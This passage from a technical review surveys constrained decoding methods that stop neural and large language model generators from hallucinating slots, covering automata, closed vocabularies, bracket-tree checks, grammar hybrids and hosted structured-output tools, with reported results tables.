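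They tested an unweighted automaton, which only accepts or rejects, and a weighted one, which has the same arrows but gives some paths more weight than others. For comparison, they also ran a word-based network with placeholders and the character network without an automaton. People judged all the test outputs, 538 for hotels and 520 for restaurants. Each cell gives the hotel figure, then the restaurant figure.

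| Generator | BLEU | Precision | Recall | No non-words | Naturalness (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, with placeholders | 45.0 / 43.2 | 0.952 / 0.956 | 0.844 / 0.793 | 0.989 / 0.994 | 1.84 / 1.91 |
| Characters, no automaton | 42.0 / 37.0 | 0.844 / 0.846 | 0.633 / 0.530 | 0.911 / 0.926 | 1.67 / 1.79 |
| Characters, unweighted automaton | 41.1 / 39.7 | 0.844 / 0.820 | 0.615 / 0.609 | 0.974 / 0.959 | 1.76 / 1.73 |
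| Characters, weighted automaton | 46.6 / 43.8 | 0.978 / 0.973 | 0.815 / 0.778 | 0.996 / 0.997 | 1.93 / 1.93 |

Goyal and colleagues define precision and recall the opposite way from how they use the terms when discussing their examples. They define precision as the share of outputs that express everything in the input, and recall as the share whose information all comes from the input. But in the discussion, they call an output "deficient in recall" because it leaves out an attribute, and they say the automaton controls precision more directly than recall. They also describe precision as correctness and recall as completeness. The definitions are probably a slip, and the discussion uses the terms in their usual sense.

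On that reading, 2.2% of the weighted version's hotel outputs stated something unsupported, compared with 4.8% of the placeholder system's. If the annotators instead followed the printed definitions, the weighted version's figure would be 18.5%.

The surprising result is that the unweighted automaton did nothing for precision. It stayed at 0.844 for hotels and fell slightly for restaurants. The output for Yummy Yummy, a cheap place that is good for dinner, shows why:

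> mmy much is a good restaurant is good for dinner .

The unweighted automaton accepts every string whose letters all occur somewhere in the meaning representation (MR), because copying can start and stop at any character, even after a single letter. It accepts "mmy", which is a piece of "yummy". "Much" may be one of the 500 common words, but the automaton would accept it anyway, because the generator can take "m", "u" and "ch" from different places in the input. The automaton also accepts "mimmmmey", the invented word it should have prevented, and "artea" for the Hotel des Arts. It would accept "french" and "indian" for Yummy Yummy, because that input contains all their letters.

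The weighted automaton makes such patchwork improbable. Goyal and colleagues tried a range of values for its single parameter, α, and kept 0.9, which made the training texts most probable. At the central state, the common words share a probability of 0.9 and the characters of the MR share the remaining 0.1. Once it starts copying, the automaton continues to the next character with probability 0.9 and returns to the centre with probability 0.1.

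The Yummy Yummy input has about 65 characters, so the probability of starting to copy at any particular one is 0.1/65, or about 0.0015. Continuing through the name multiplies the automaton's probability by 0.9 at each character. Stopping and restarting elsewhere multiplies it by 0.1 × 0.0015, a factor nearly 6,000 times smaller. With these weights, the generator produced "yummy yummy is cheap and good for dinner".

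But the weights don't rule out any output, since both automata accept the same strings. Precision rose from 0.844 to 0.978 because the weights favor long copies and common words, and a sufficiently confident network could still override them.

The list of common words is also the same for every input. "Accepts", "credit" and "cards" are on it because some hotels in the data accept credit cards, so the generator can use them even for a hotel whose MR doesn't mention payment. A shared list is enough to stop non-words and invented names, which was Goyal and colleagues' goal, but stopping hallucinated slots would require a list that changes with the input.

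### Putting the wording into the input

Elder, O'Connor and Foster (2020), in *How to Make Neural Natural Language Generation as Reliable as Templates*, proposed a list that does change. They first counted surface forms, the different ways of wording a slot and its value. The E2E training texts have an average of 133 surface forms per slot value, whereas the neural systems they examined used about three. For a cheap price range, people had written 75 surface forms, while two well-known systems used only "cheap" and "cheap price range". They reasoned that if neural generators hardly vary their wording anyway, little is lost by choosing the wording for them.

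To prepare the training data, they used patterns adapted from Dušek and colleagues' slot-matching script to find the words that express each slot in a human-written text, then added those words to the input. If the text said "5 star rating" for a customer rating of 5 out of 5, the input listed the slot and its value, followed by "5 star rating". If the text left out a slot, the input had "missing" in that place. If the text mentioned an attribute that the MR lacked, they ignored it. For test inputs, they used the most common surface form in the training data, since looking at the human text would be cheating.

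Once the input contains the wording, a program can identify the content words the sentence needs. Elder and colleagues proposed limiting the decoder's vocabulary to those words plus a couple of hundred function words such as "the" and "in", and requiring the search to produce all the listed surface forms and no others. For Blue Spice, the allowed words would include "Italian" and "riverside" but not "French", "cheap" or "family-friendly". The generator could not invent a price range when the input lacked one, regardless of its training.

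They didn't run this version. They found the task easy enough for the network that they added only one rule to the beam search, which bars "restaurant" from the output when it is not in the input. The rule targets this word because the human-written texts often use it without support from the input.

The table shows how many of the 630 test outputs the slot-matching script marked correct. The baseline is the same network, with a copy mechanism but without the surface forms or the rule. The challenge winner is Juraska and colleagues' system.

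| System | Correct | Added slots only | Missing slots only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 426 | 13 | 191 | 0 |
| Surface forms and the "restaurant" rule | 630 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winner of the E2E challenge | 582 | 0 | 23 | 25 |
| Handwritten templates | 630 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect score is stronger evidence for the surface forms than for constrained decoding. Of the baseline's 204 faulty outputs, 191 had only omissions, and forbidding words cannot make the network mention a slot it would have left out. The word "missing" is the more likely explanation. In the original data, the text sometimes omits a slot that is in the input, and nothing in the input marks the omission. In the new data, "missing" marks the slots that the text omits, and at test time no slot carries that mark. Dušek and colleagues removed much the same noise by correcting the MRs, and omissions dropped sharply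 there too.

The rule could have fixed at most the 13 outputs with additions. Elder and colleagues report no run without it, so how many of the 13 it fixed is unknown. They may have needed the rule because they ignored unsupported attributes when building the inputs but left them in the training texts.

The scoring also has a weakness, because the patterns used to build the inputs and those used to score the outputs both came from Dušek and colleagues' script. Every surface form in a test input is a phrase the patterns had already matched, so a network that repeats it will pass. If the patterns don't cover some way of stating an attribute, that wording never enters the inputs, and the scoring misses it too. The scoring would also miss an invented remark about the service.

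The script was accurate on TGen's repetitive outputs, and these outputs are also repetitive by design, so the true score is probably close to 630. An independent human check would have established it. Even if all 630 outputs are correct, the true rate of additions could still be almost 0.5% at 95% confidence, and many E2E test MRs leave few slots that a system could wrongly add.

BLEU fell from 68.2 to 62.8, but the sentences were not necessarily worse. The human-written references often omit slots, so a complete sentence may match them less well. The handwritten templates, which also express every slot, scored 56.6, while the baseline had the highest BLEU of all the systems compared and the fewest correct outputs. The system's outputs were also short, averaging 23 tokens compared with 32 for the templates. For one meaning representation, the system wrote "Blue Spice is a coffee shop in the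 city centre", where the templates had "located in the city centre area".

Elder and colleagues accept the loss of variety, arguing that a business needs reliability first and can add variety later. They think the main weakness is the work of finding surface forms, since each new dataset needs its own patterns.

The proposed closed vocabulary would also require someone to decide whether words such as "serves" and "located" go on the shared list. If "not" is on the list, the generator can describe a family-friendly pub as not family-friendly. The generator can also swap values. If the input gives a high customer rating and a moderate price range, it can write "a high price range and a moderate customer rating", because every word in that phrase is allowed.

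### Repeating the input exactly

The strictest form of the rule also fixes the word order, which suits tasks where the output is the input with something added. In sequence labelling, for example, a model receives a sentence and returns it with tags around the names of people, places and organisations. Without this constraint, language models often alter the sentence, especially in languages they handle less well.

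*Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* prevents this with a small automaton. At each step, the model can write the next word of the input, open a tag if none is open, or close a tag that already contains at least one word. If the tokeniser splits a word into several tokens, the model has to copy all of them. It can stop only when it has copied the whole sentence and closed every tag.

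The model mT0-XL, trained on English and tested on 19 African languages, made two kinds of error without the automaton. It changed words, writing "California" for "Kaliforni" and "okudludlule" for the Zulu "okudlula". It also split words as if they were English, turning "waseThekwini" into "wase" and "Thekwini". In some languages, these errors affected more than half of the sentences.

The automaton raised the average F1 from 59.8 to 65.7. The gain was largest in languages that attach prefixes to names, such as Shona (24.3 to 54.0) and Zulu (39.2 to 66.7). It was negligible in English (93.2 to 93.3).

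Most of that gain probably came from preventing split words. The scoring uses the position of each tagged word, so "California" in place of "Kaliforni" still counts as correct, while an extra word shifts all the later labels. The F1 scores are therefore a poor measure of how much hallucination the automaton removed, even though it removes all of it by design. Larger versions of mT0 changed fewer words but split words just as often.

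*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026) applies the same idea to current open-weight models. Its program works on bytes instead of whole words, so a tag can begin or end inside a word. This matters for marking translation errors, 22% of which start or finish partway through a word, often at an incorrect ending. The restriction applies only to the answer, so models that reason first can do so freely.

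Without the restriction, 34.6% of the outputs failed to reproduce the input. With it, 0.022% failed (56 of 255,312). In those cases the model either never finished its reasoning or reached its token limit before it had copied everything. The restriction didn't measurably slow generation.

The restriction could not help the models decide what to tag. When they marked an organisation's name in news text with exactly the right boundaries, they labelled it a place 31.7% of the time. On four of the six datasets, models did better when they just listed the passages they found, although 8.5% of the passages listed this way could not be located in the input.

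Copying is harder when the model first has to find the passage in a long document. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to reproduce contract clauses, passages from scientific articles, code and random strings. On average, 52% of the outputs were exact. Some of the others contained a small error, such as "Ipv" for "IPv" in the middle of a random key, while others ran past the end of the passage or stopped at the first full stop.

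Masking every token that did not continue the source left the average at 52%. It helped with code but failed on every contract, because the task required clauses in a structured format that the mask did not allow for. Zhang and colleagues explain that such rules cannot be used to determine where the requested passage starts and ends. Their method, CopyGen, trains a small add-on to control when to copy, how far, and when to stop, and it raised the average to 70%. Fine-tuning the models on the tasks raised it to 91% without any restriction, so much of the difficulty was in learning what each task required.

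Output is easier to restrict when the input is an MR, because the MR marks where each value begins and ends. A program can store the current values in a trie, a tree in which strings with the same beginning share a branch, and restrict the model to its branches. Štulc and Drchal mention an earlier system, GENRE, that writes entity names this way. If Goyal and colleagues' model used a trie of whole values instead of substrings, it could not start copying in the middle of "yummy" or stop before the end of the name, so it could not copy "mmy". "Cheap" would still need a separate rule, since a model can write it as an ordinary word without copying it.

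## Matching the output's structure to the input during decoding

A closed vocabulary can keep "family-friendly" out of a sentence, but it doesn't record which slot each word expresses, so the generator can still put "high" with the price when it belongs with the customer rating. One way to track the slots is to train the network to label its phrases as it writes them. A program can then compare the labels with the MR at every step and block any that don't match.

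In 2019, Balakrishnan, Rao and colleagues at Facebook built a generator that matches the output's structure to the input during decoding, and described it in *Constrained Decoding for Neural NLG from Compositional Representations in Task-Oriented Dialogue*.

### A sentence with its slots marked

Their MR is a tree instead of a list. Slots that belong in one clause sit under a dialogue act, such as INFORM, and dialogue acts can sit under a discourse relation (JOIN, CONTRAST or JUSTIFY). A flat E2E list doesn't indicate whether the sentence should contrast a pub's high rating with its unsuitability for families, but a tree lets the system's designer specify this.

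The generator is an ordinary sequence-to-sequence network with attention. It reads the tree as a string of brackets and labels, and writes a sentence with the same kind of brackets in it:

```
[INFORM [NAME Blue Spice ] is a [FAMILY_FRIENDLY_YES family-friendly ] [EAT_TYPE_PUB pub ] ]
```

Deleting the brackets and labels leaves "Blue Spice is a family-friendly pub". (In the real system, the name is still a placeholder at this stage.)

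Unlike placeholders, brackets can cover yes/no slots, because a bracket can go around any phrase. If a slot has only a few values, the label can include the value, so the decoder can't use the label for a cheap pub when the meaning representation specifies an expensive one.

### Checking each bracket against the tree

Take a made-up forecast for a sunny but windy Saturday:

```
CONTRAST
    INFORM (a)
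        DAY         Saturday
        CONDITION   sun
    INFORM (b)
        DAY         Saturday
        WIND        strong
```

The network should produce something like this:

```
[CONTRAST [INFORM [DAY Saturday ] will be [CONDITION sunny ] ] but [INFORM [WIND very windy ] ] ]
```

The program accepts every ordinary word and checks only the brackets and the end marker. The table shows how it responds to some tokens the network might propose.

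| Last thing written | Proposed token | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `[CONTRAST` | Accepted | It is the top of the tree |
| `[CONTRAST` | `[INFORM` | Accepted | It could be (a) or (b) |
| `[INFORM` | `[DAY` | Accepted | Both (a) and (b) have a day |
| `[DAY Saturday ]` | `]` | Rejected | (a) still needs its condition, and (b) its wind |
| "will be" | `[RAIN` | Rejected | The tree has no rain |
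| "will be" | `[CONDITION` | Accepted | (a) has a condition |
| `[CONDITION sunny ]` | `[CONDITION` | Rejected | The clause has already stated it |
| `[CONDITION sunny ]` | `]` | Accepted | (a) is complete |
| "but" | End of sentence | Rejected | (b) is missing |
| `[WIND very windy ]` | `]` | Accepted | (b) lacks its day, but (a) has stated it |

An opening bracket must name a child of the current node that the output has not yet expressed. This blocks additions and repetitions. A closing bracket or end marker can appear only after the output has covered all the children of the current node, which blocks omissions. The program applies these checks after each step of the beam search and masks the scores of partial sentences that fail, leaving room in the beam for others.

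When the network opens the first INFORM, the program can't yet determine which of the two clauses is being written, because the children of a CONTRAST may come in either order. (Those of a JOIN must keep the order of the tree.) If the program committed to (b), it would wrongly reject `[CONDITION` later, so it keeps a separate record for each possible match. Each match remains possible after `[DAY`, but `[CONDITION` rules out (b). The program rejects a token only if no record can accept it. The number of records could become large, but Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the ambiguity soon disappears in practice.

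Repeated values need an exception, since few people would write "Saturday will be sunny but Saturday will be very windy". Before decoding starts, the program groups nodes that have the same value, and it requires only one node from each group to appear. The sentence may also give the day only in the second clause, as in "It will be sunny but very windy on Saturday".

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix has two errors. Its first test uses "or" where it needs "and", so as printed it accepts every token. It also treats each repeated slot as a substitute for itself, so the sentence could omit both mentions of Saturday.

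### Results on restaurants and weather

For the weather data, crowd workers wrote questions, such as whether they would need an umbrella. A program generated forecasts and turned them into trees, and trained annotators wrote the answers and marked the words that corresponded to each node. This produced 33,493 examples. About a third of the 3,121 test examples had a tree structure that never occurred in training.

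The E2E data had no such markings, so Balakrishnan and colleagues added them automatically. They used a parser that looked for contrasts marked by "but", a model that divides text into segments, and Juraska and colleagues' slot aligner. These annotations are much noisier than the weather ones.

The comparison covers four versions of the generator. The first received a flat list, and the second also received the number of contrasts, joins and sentences to write. The other two took trees as input and produced trees as output, one without the constraint and one with it. Tree accuracy is the percentage of outputs whose brackets match the input tree, allowing for repeats that the sentence leaves out. People judged whether each output was correct. The harder E2E cases have contrasts, and the harder weather cases have contrasts, justifications or new combinations of slots. Each cell gives the E2E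 figure, then the weather figure.

| Generator | Tree accuracy | Correct | Correct, harder cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | – | 63.85% / 77.09% | 30.87% / 79.04% |
| Flat list with counts | – | 69.02% / 81.56% | 42.29% / 83.93% |
| Tree | 94.86% / 92.5% | 83.85% / 87.61% | 54.35% / 85.97% |
| Tree with constraint | 99.25% / 96.92% | 85.89% / 91.82% | 66.09% / 93.44% |

Most of the improvement over the flat list came from using trees. The constraint added another two percentage points of correctness on E2E and four on weather, with larger gains on the harder cases. It had almost no effect on BLEU or on people's ratings of grammaticality.

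The comparison between flat lists and trees slightly favors the trees. The judges compared each output, including its contrasts, with a human-written reference, but only the generators that read trees had information about which attributes the reference contrasted. The comparison between the two tree versions is fairer because both had the same input. But "correct" still covers additions, omissions and missing contrasts together, with no separate count of hallucinated slots.

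For about 1.5% of the weather inputs, the constrained generator produced no valid output. It usually got stuck repeating a word, as in "will be be be". Balakrishnan and colleagues left these inputs out of the results for all the generators. If we count them as errors, correctness with the constraint falls from 91.82% to about 90.4%. Correctness without the constraint would reach only 87.8% even if every excluded input had produced a correct output, so the exclusion doesn't account for the gain. Oddly, about 3% of the constrained weather outputs still failed the tree check after the exclusion. Any output that obeyed the rules to the end should pass, and the paper doesn't explain the failures.

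A bigger discrepancy is the one between the 99.25% tree accuracy on E2E and the 85.89% that people judged correct. Balakrishnan and colleagues examined 35 cases where the two measures disagreed:

- In 22 of them, the automatic annotation had left something out of the tree that the reference mentioned. The output could match the tree perfectly and still look incomplete beside the reference.
- In six, the annotators were confused, for instance about whether £20–30 counts as moderately priced.
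- The other seven were real errors, such as hallucinated content or the wrong words inside the right bracket.

Human correctness therefore understates how faithful these outputs were to their inputs, and tree accuracy overstates it. If the 35 cases are typical, between 1% and 5% of the constrained E2E outputs contained a real error that did not show in the brackets. Judging outputs against the MR would have avoided the understatement, but the annotators worked faster and agreed more when they compared outputs with the reference, because the trees are hard to read.

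### Writing a forbidden slot without its bracket

Some of those hidden errors come from a bypass that Balakrishnan and colleagues discovered. The constraint applies to brackets but not to words, so the network can express a forbidden slot by writing the words with no bracket around them. Here is the Saturday forecast again:

```
[CONTRAST [INFORM [DAY Saturday ] will be warm and [CONDITION sunny ] ] but [INFORM [WIND very windy ] ] ]
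```

Constrained decoding checks the output's brackets against the input tree, so it can miss a hallucinated slot that the network expresses without a bracket. For example, if the tree contains no temperature, the decoder blocks a temperature bracket but allows the word "warm". The output also counts as correct in tree accuracy, because all its brackets are legal. This error is most likely when the input is unusual.

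Noisy annotation probably encourages this bypass. In the 22 cases above, the human-written text mentioned something that was not in its tree. If the training texts have the same fault, the network can learn from them to write about an attribute without marking it. Better annotation would then reduce the bypass as well as make the scores more reliable. This is an inference, since nobody in these studies retrained the generator on cleaner brackets.

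Balakrishnan and colleagues tried a second network that tags the slots in a finished sentence. It works from the words, so it can find a slot that has no bracket. After they removed outputs with apparent hallucinations, correctness rose from 85.89% to 87.44% on E2E and from 91.82% to 93.84% on weather. They don't report how many outputs the filter discarded, and a system would need a fallback output in those cases.

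The brackets are also useful as a check after generation. Balakrishnan and colleagues ran beam search without the constraint, then chose the candidate whose brackets best matched the tree. This gave a tree accuracy of 97.6% on E2E and 95.4% on weather, achieving well over half of the constraint's gain. The constraint does better because it removes bad candidates early, so the search can explore more good ones.

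Arun, Batra and colleagues (2020), in *Best Practices for Data-Efficient Modeling in NLG*, describe how Facebook used the check in its products. If the brackets did not match the tree, the system discarded the sentence and used a template instead. In their experience, every output that failed the check was wrong, but passing did not guarantee that an output was right. One of their small models for reminders had a tree accuracy of 96.3%, but only 84% of its outputs were acceptable in a sample chosen to be difficult, largely because the model put things in the wrong order. Tense errors could also pass the check.

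### Improving the network and the constraint

The constraint can only select from outputs to which the network gives high probability, so a better network should help. *A Tree-to-Sequence Model for Neural NLG in Task-Oriented Dialog* (Rao, Upasani and colleagues, 2019) replaced the encoder with one that follows the branches of the tree instead of reading it as a string. On weather inputs with at least one discourse relation, tree accuracy was 83.3% for the original network, 88.8% with the new encoder alone, 91.6% with the constraint alone and 94.1% with both.

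In one E2E example from Rao and colleagues, the original network left out the Italian food. The version with the new encoder mentioned it but contrasted the wrong attributes, and adding the decoding constraint corrected the contrast. They still found hallucinated content in the outputs, especially for hard inputs and attributes absent from training.

*Self-Training for Compositional Neural NLG in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Li, Stevens-Guille et al., 2021) addresses some practical faults in the constraint. The original program checked each token after beam search had chosen it, and could reject every candidate. The new version works out which brackets are legal before beam search chooses, and masks the others. It also allows a placeholder only inside the matching bracket, so that a city can't appear where the day should be. Other words remain unrestricted, and the network can still get stuck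 repeating them. When that happens, the system uses the network's unconstrained output instead, which is usually much better but hasn't been checked.

Speed was a more serious obstacle. On one graphics processor, their network generated 925 responses a second without the constraint and 13 with it. With BART, a larger pretrained model, the rate fell from 25 to 1.8. This slowdown ruled out the method for a dialogue system that had to answer quickly. It can't be inherent in checking brackets, since the tagging constraint that Štulc and Drchal built in 2026 added no measurable time.

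Li and colleagues applied the constraint only during training. They made about 137,000 new weather meaning representations by deleting branches from existing ones, had the constrained generator write a sentence for each, and trained the network on the results. They then fine-tuned it on the human-written data and repeated the process. With all the human-written data, this method raised BART's tree accuracy from 98.0% to 99.3%. With only 2% of that data, about 500 examples, it matched ordinary training on the full set.

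Training the network on constrained sentences gives up the guarantee, because the finished network can still open a forbidden bracket, though it does so less often. This training also can't teach the network to avoid bypassing the constraint with unmarked slots, because the constrained sentences may contain them too.

More recent work with bracketed output mostly concerns grammar. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024) includes a task where a language model must write a sentence's parse tree with every word included and all brackets balanced. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) compares ways of writing a sentence and its syntax tree as one sequence. These brackets mark noun phrases and verb phrases, so they can't show whether the input supports a phrase's content.

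### Constraining the move from slot to slot

Balakrishnan and colleagues' method needs training texts with every slot marked. Shen's segment-by-segment generator, described in *Neural Data-to-Text Generation via Jointly Learning the Segmentation and Correspondence*, learns the markings itself. It chooses a slot, writes a few words about it, then chooses the next. Given an expensive pub called Clowns that doesn't suit families, it wrote the segments "Clowns", "is a child-free", ", expensive" and "pub." In training, it adds up the probabilities of all the ways to divide a text into segments and assign them to slots, so the text needs no annotation.

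The generator can choose only among slots that the input contains. Shen and colleagues added three rules: segments must not be empty, no slot may have two segments, and the text can't end until every slot has had one. The program checks these rules as it generates each segment, so it needs no second pass over the text.

The table shows what each rule contributed and includes two systems built from handwritten rules. Each cell gives the number of wrong, repeated and missing facts that annotators found.

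| Generator | E2E (120 texts) | WebNLG (140 texts) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention with copying | 15 / 1 / 29 | 43 / 26 / 42 |
| Segments, none empty | 0 / 1 / 15 | 26 / 19 / 31 |
| Also no slot twice | 0 / 0 / 13 | 18 / 2 / 24 |
| Also every slot covered | 0 / 0 / 3 | 23 / 4 / 5 |
| Grammar rules | 0 / 0 / 21 | 29 / 6 / 28 |

(The last row is a different system for each dataset.)

On WebNLG, the last rule cut missing facts from 24 to 5, but wrong facts rose from 18 to 23. The increase could be chance in a sample this small, but Shen and colleagues expect such an effect because a generator that has to keep writing has more opportunities to make mistakes. A designer who cares most about hallucinated slots might prefer to let the generator stop early.

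All three missing facts on E2E occurred because the generator chose the familyFriendly slot and then wrote only a full stop, which satisfied the rule. This error is the reverse of the bypass, since the slot has a label but no words, and a simple filter can catch it.

A similar bypass is possible here. Phrases such as "it is" and "and" don't belong to any slot, so Shen and colleagues gave the generator an extra "null" option for them. While writing a null segment, the generator receives no information from the input and relies entirely on word patterns, so nothing prevents it from adding an unsupported claim, such as that the pub is cheap. The annotators found no wrong facts in the 120 E2E texts, but the true share of texts with wrong facts could still be as high as about 2.5%.

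### Grammars that supply every word

Older, grammar-based realisers do not have this gap. They build a sentence from handwritten rules, each of which expresses a particular part of the input. They track which parts they have covered and finish when none are left, which is where Balakrishnan and colleagues got the idea for their bracket checks. Because words can enter the sentence only through a rule, no unmarked words can introduce an invented slot. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that such realisers can prevent hallucination entirely, but require someone to write a grammar.

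The grammar also has to be correct. The grammar-based WebNLG system in the table made 29 wrong statements, more than the segment generator, although the grammar-based system for the eight restaurant slots made none.

A grammar can limit the output to true statements while a neural network selects natural wording. Researchers have built such hybrids since 1995, at first with simple word-sequence statistics instead of a neural network. *The Whole Truth and Nothing But the Truth* (Fang, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to an assistant that answers questions about a calendar. For each question, the program applies its rules to the search result and builds a small grammar for the answer. A rule for events on a given date, for example, has the template "I found … event …. It's …", with gaps for the number, the date and the event. Beam search then looks for the most probable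 answer under a fine-tuned language model and drops any partial answer that the grammar can't complete.

Crowd workers judged 297 answers from each of several systems:

| System | Grammatical | Relevant | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentence from the grammar | 62.3% | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| Language model alone | 98.7% | 93.3% | 82.2% |
| Language model within the grammar | 99.0% | 96.6% | 91.6% |
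| Reference answers | 99.0% | 98.0% | 92.3% |

The rules alone made the answers as truthful as the references but often ungrammatical ("I found 2 event"). The language model fixed the grammar. Only 92.3% of the references were judged truthful. Fang and colleagues examined the 23 that were not and attributed them to bad data, crowd workers' mistakes and tied votes, so the combined system was about as truthful as this test could show.

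In a smaller test on MultiWOZ, two of the researchers rated 100 answers from their system and found all of them truthful, compared with 89 from an existing neural system. Only four of the existing system's 11 failures were hallucinations, and the other seven came from faulty placeholders.

The calendar grammar has 187 rules, which the team wrote within hours, and the MultiWOZ grammar has 14. Fang and colleagues expect more complex domains to need much more work. Unlike Balakrishnan and colleagues' trees, their grammars also don't require an answer to include everything. When a user asked for any events during the previous March, the system replied only "Looks like it," while the reference answer named an event and gave its date and time.

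## Constraining large language models

Fang and colleagues could combine a grammar with a language model because they ran the model themselves and controlled the search. This is harder with a large language model because it generates text in pieces of words, and a program has to translate every rule about words into a rule about those pieces. The model also often runs on another company's servers, behind an interface that accepts only certain kinds of rule.

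### From allowed strings to allowed word pieces

The developer first describes the allowed outputs, usually with a regular expression or a grammar. A program compiles the description into an automaton like that of Goyal and colleagues, whose state records how far the output has progressed. If the format allows nested brackets, the automaton also needs a stack to track the open ones.

Next, the program works out which word pieces fit each state. Suppose the model must name one of two coffee shops, Cotto or Cocum, and its vocabulary has only twelve pieces: C, Co, Cot, Cotton, c, cum, um, n, o, t, to and tto. The program follows each piece letter by letter from the current state and keeps the ones that could still lead to an allowed name.

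| Text so far | Allowed pieces | Some blocked pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | C, Co, Cot | Cotton, to, cum |
| Co | c, cum, t, tto | o, to |
| Cot | t, to | o, tto |
| Cott | o | to |
| Cotto | None (the name is complete) | n |

At each step, the program looks up the current state, masks every piece that state does not allow, and moves to a new state after the model chooses a piece. If free text follows the name, the rule in the last row must require a space or punctuation mark first. Otherwise, the model can add "n" and change the coffee shop's name from "Cotto" to "Cotton".

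Model vocabularies are so large that programs do much of this work in advance. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes two widely used tools. Outlines turns a description of the format into a finite-state machine, and XGrammar compiles a grammar and stores the allowed pieces as a bitmask, with one bit per piece. Grammars take longer to prepare because their symbols rarely line up with word pieces. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give the example of a model that has written "b" and "v" in a logic formula. The parser has not yet received a complete operator, so a second component has to record that only `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor` remain possible. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, present a method that does this preparation about 18 times faster than earlier methods.

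The same name can also have several splits. The twelve pieces spell Cotto in eight ways, including Cot + to and Co + tto. A tokeniser normally splits a given text in one fixed way, so mostly one of these appears in training. A program that checks characters accepts all eight, so the mask can push the model towards a rare one. If the mask stops the model from writing "Cotton", for instance, the most likely piece left might be C, which starts a split that was rare in training. The program could store only the tokeniser's own split, but that split may change after a space or a quotation mark.

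In *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions*, Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi (2025) had models fill slots in database queries and found that some tokens run past the end of a slot, such as "1;", which joins a value to the punctuation after it. When their program constrained each slot separately, it blocked these tokens, and a model could keep adding digits because it had no way to end the number. They solved this by including the neighbouring tokens of the fixed text in each slot, which raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on one benchmark from 79% to 92%.

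Spacing also affects accuracy. When Jivani and colleagues put two to five spaces between the words of the fixed text, the same model's accuracy fell from 92% to 58%. JSON Schema, a common language for describing formats, doesn't specify where spaces go, and tools handle them differently. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) reports 73% accuracy for Llama 3 with Outlines and 69% with XGrammar on the same task.

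A list of allowed words needs similar care, because if the program allows every word piece that occurs in the input, the model can join pieces of different words, much as Goyal and colleagues' automaton could join letters. A list also can't enforce structure. In *Dialogue Meaning Representation for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2022) converted fast-food orders into nested brackets and masked every token that was neither in the customer's words nor in the list of labels. The brackets could still fail to match, so a second program had to repair them.

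### What a hosted model exposes

A company that offers a model through an interface usually does the masking itself. The user sends a JSON schema with the prompt, and the provider returns text that should fit it. For the Blue Spice MR, a schema could require a list of phrases, each labelled with one of the five slots in the input:

```
[{"slot": "name", "text": "Blue Spice"},
 {"slot": "food", "text": "serves cheap Italian food"}]
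```

The schema can block a familyFriendly label, but the "text" field accepts any string, so the model can still put "cheap" under the food label. Balakrishnan and colleagues found the same bypass with brackets. The schema could instead list complete phrases to choose from, but someone would have to write them. As with placeholders, the list of slots has to come from the current MR.

Structured-output options usually don't let developers supply a mask that changes at every step. They also don't show how much probability the provider's mask removed, so developers can't log that as a warning sign.

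Providers differ in which rules they accept. In the tests in *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), OpenAI's interface could enforce XML, Markdown and LaTeX as well as JSON, while Anthropic's and xAI's enforced only JSON. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) compared six tools, including OpenAI's and Gemini's, partly on how many JSON Schema features they supported. A developer should therefore check that the chosen service enforces the feature the rule depends on.

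Enforcement can also fail. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models produced valid JSON on 115 audio-based tasks, with and without the provider's enforcement. With enforcement, the rate rose from 86% to 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77% to 87% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but fell from 87% to 81% for GPT-5.4. One possible cause is that some outputs reached their length limit before the final closing bracket. Programs that use such a service still have to check the output.

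### Why masking distorts the model's choices

A mask checks whether a valid sentence is still possible, but not how likely the model is to write one. Suppose Cotto's MR has no price range and a rule blocks all price words. The model starts with "Cotto has" with probability 0.9 and "Cotto is" with probability 0.1. After "Cotto has", it nearly always mentions prices, so its continuation satisfies the rule with probability only 0.01, compared with 0.9 after "Cotto is".

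Neither opening contains a price word, so masking leaves their probabilities alone and picks "Cotto has" 90% of the time. To choose among valid sentences according to the model's own probabilities, one has to multiply each opening's probability by its share of valid continuations:

$$P(\text{Cotto has}\mid\text{valid})=\frac{0.9\times0.01}{0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.9}=\frac{0.009}{0.099}\approx0.09$$

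The correct figure is about 9%, so masking produces this opening ten times too often. The sentence then has to end with something the model gave a very low probability. Because the rule only covers prices, that might be "a family-friendly atmosphere", which is another hallucinated slot.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact rule for choosing each token. Let *h* be the probability that the model, continuing freely from a given text, ends with a valid output. Then

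$$p(y_t=w\mid y_{<t},x,\text{valid})=p(y_t=w\mid y_{<t},x)\,\frac{h(y_{<t}w)}{h(y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. In the example, *h* is 0.01 after "Cotto has", 0.9 after "Cotto is" and 0.099 before either. Masking in effect replaces *h* with 1 wherever it is above zero. The true value is generally out of reach, because computing it means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations.

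Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated the distortion with Mixtral 8x7B. They asked the model for a string of zeros and ones that ended in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. When they masked its output with a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, but after a 0 the only valid string was 00000, which does not end in 1.

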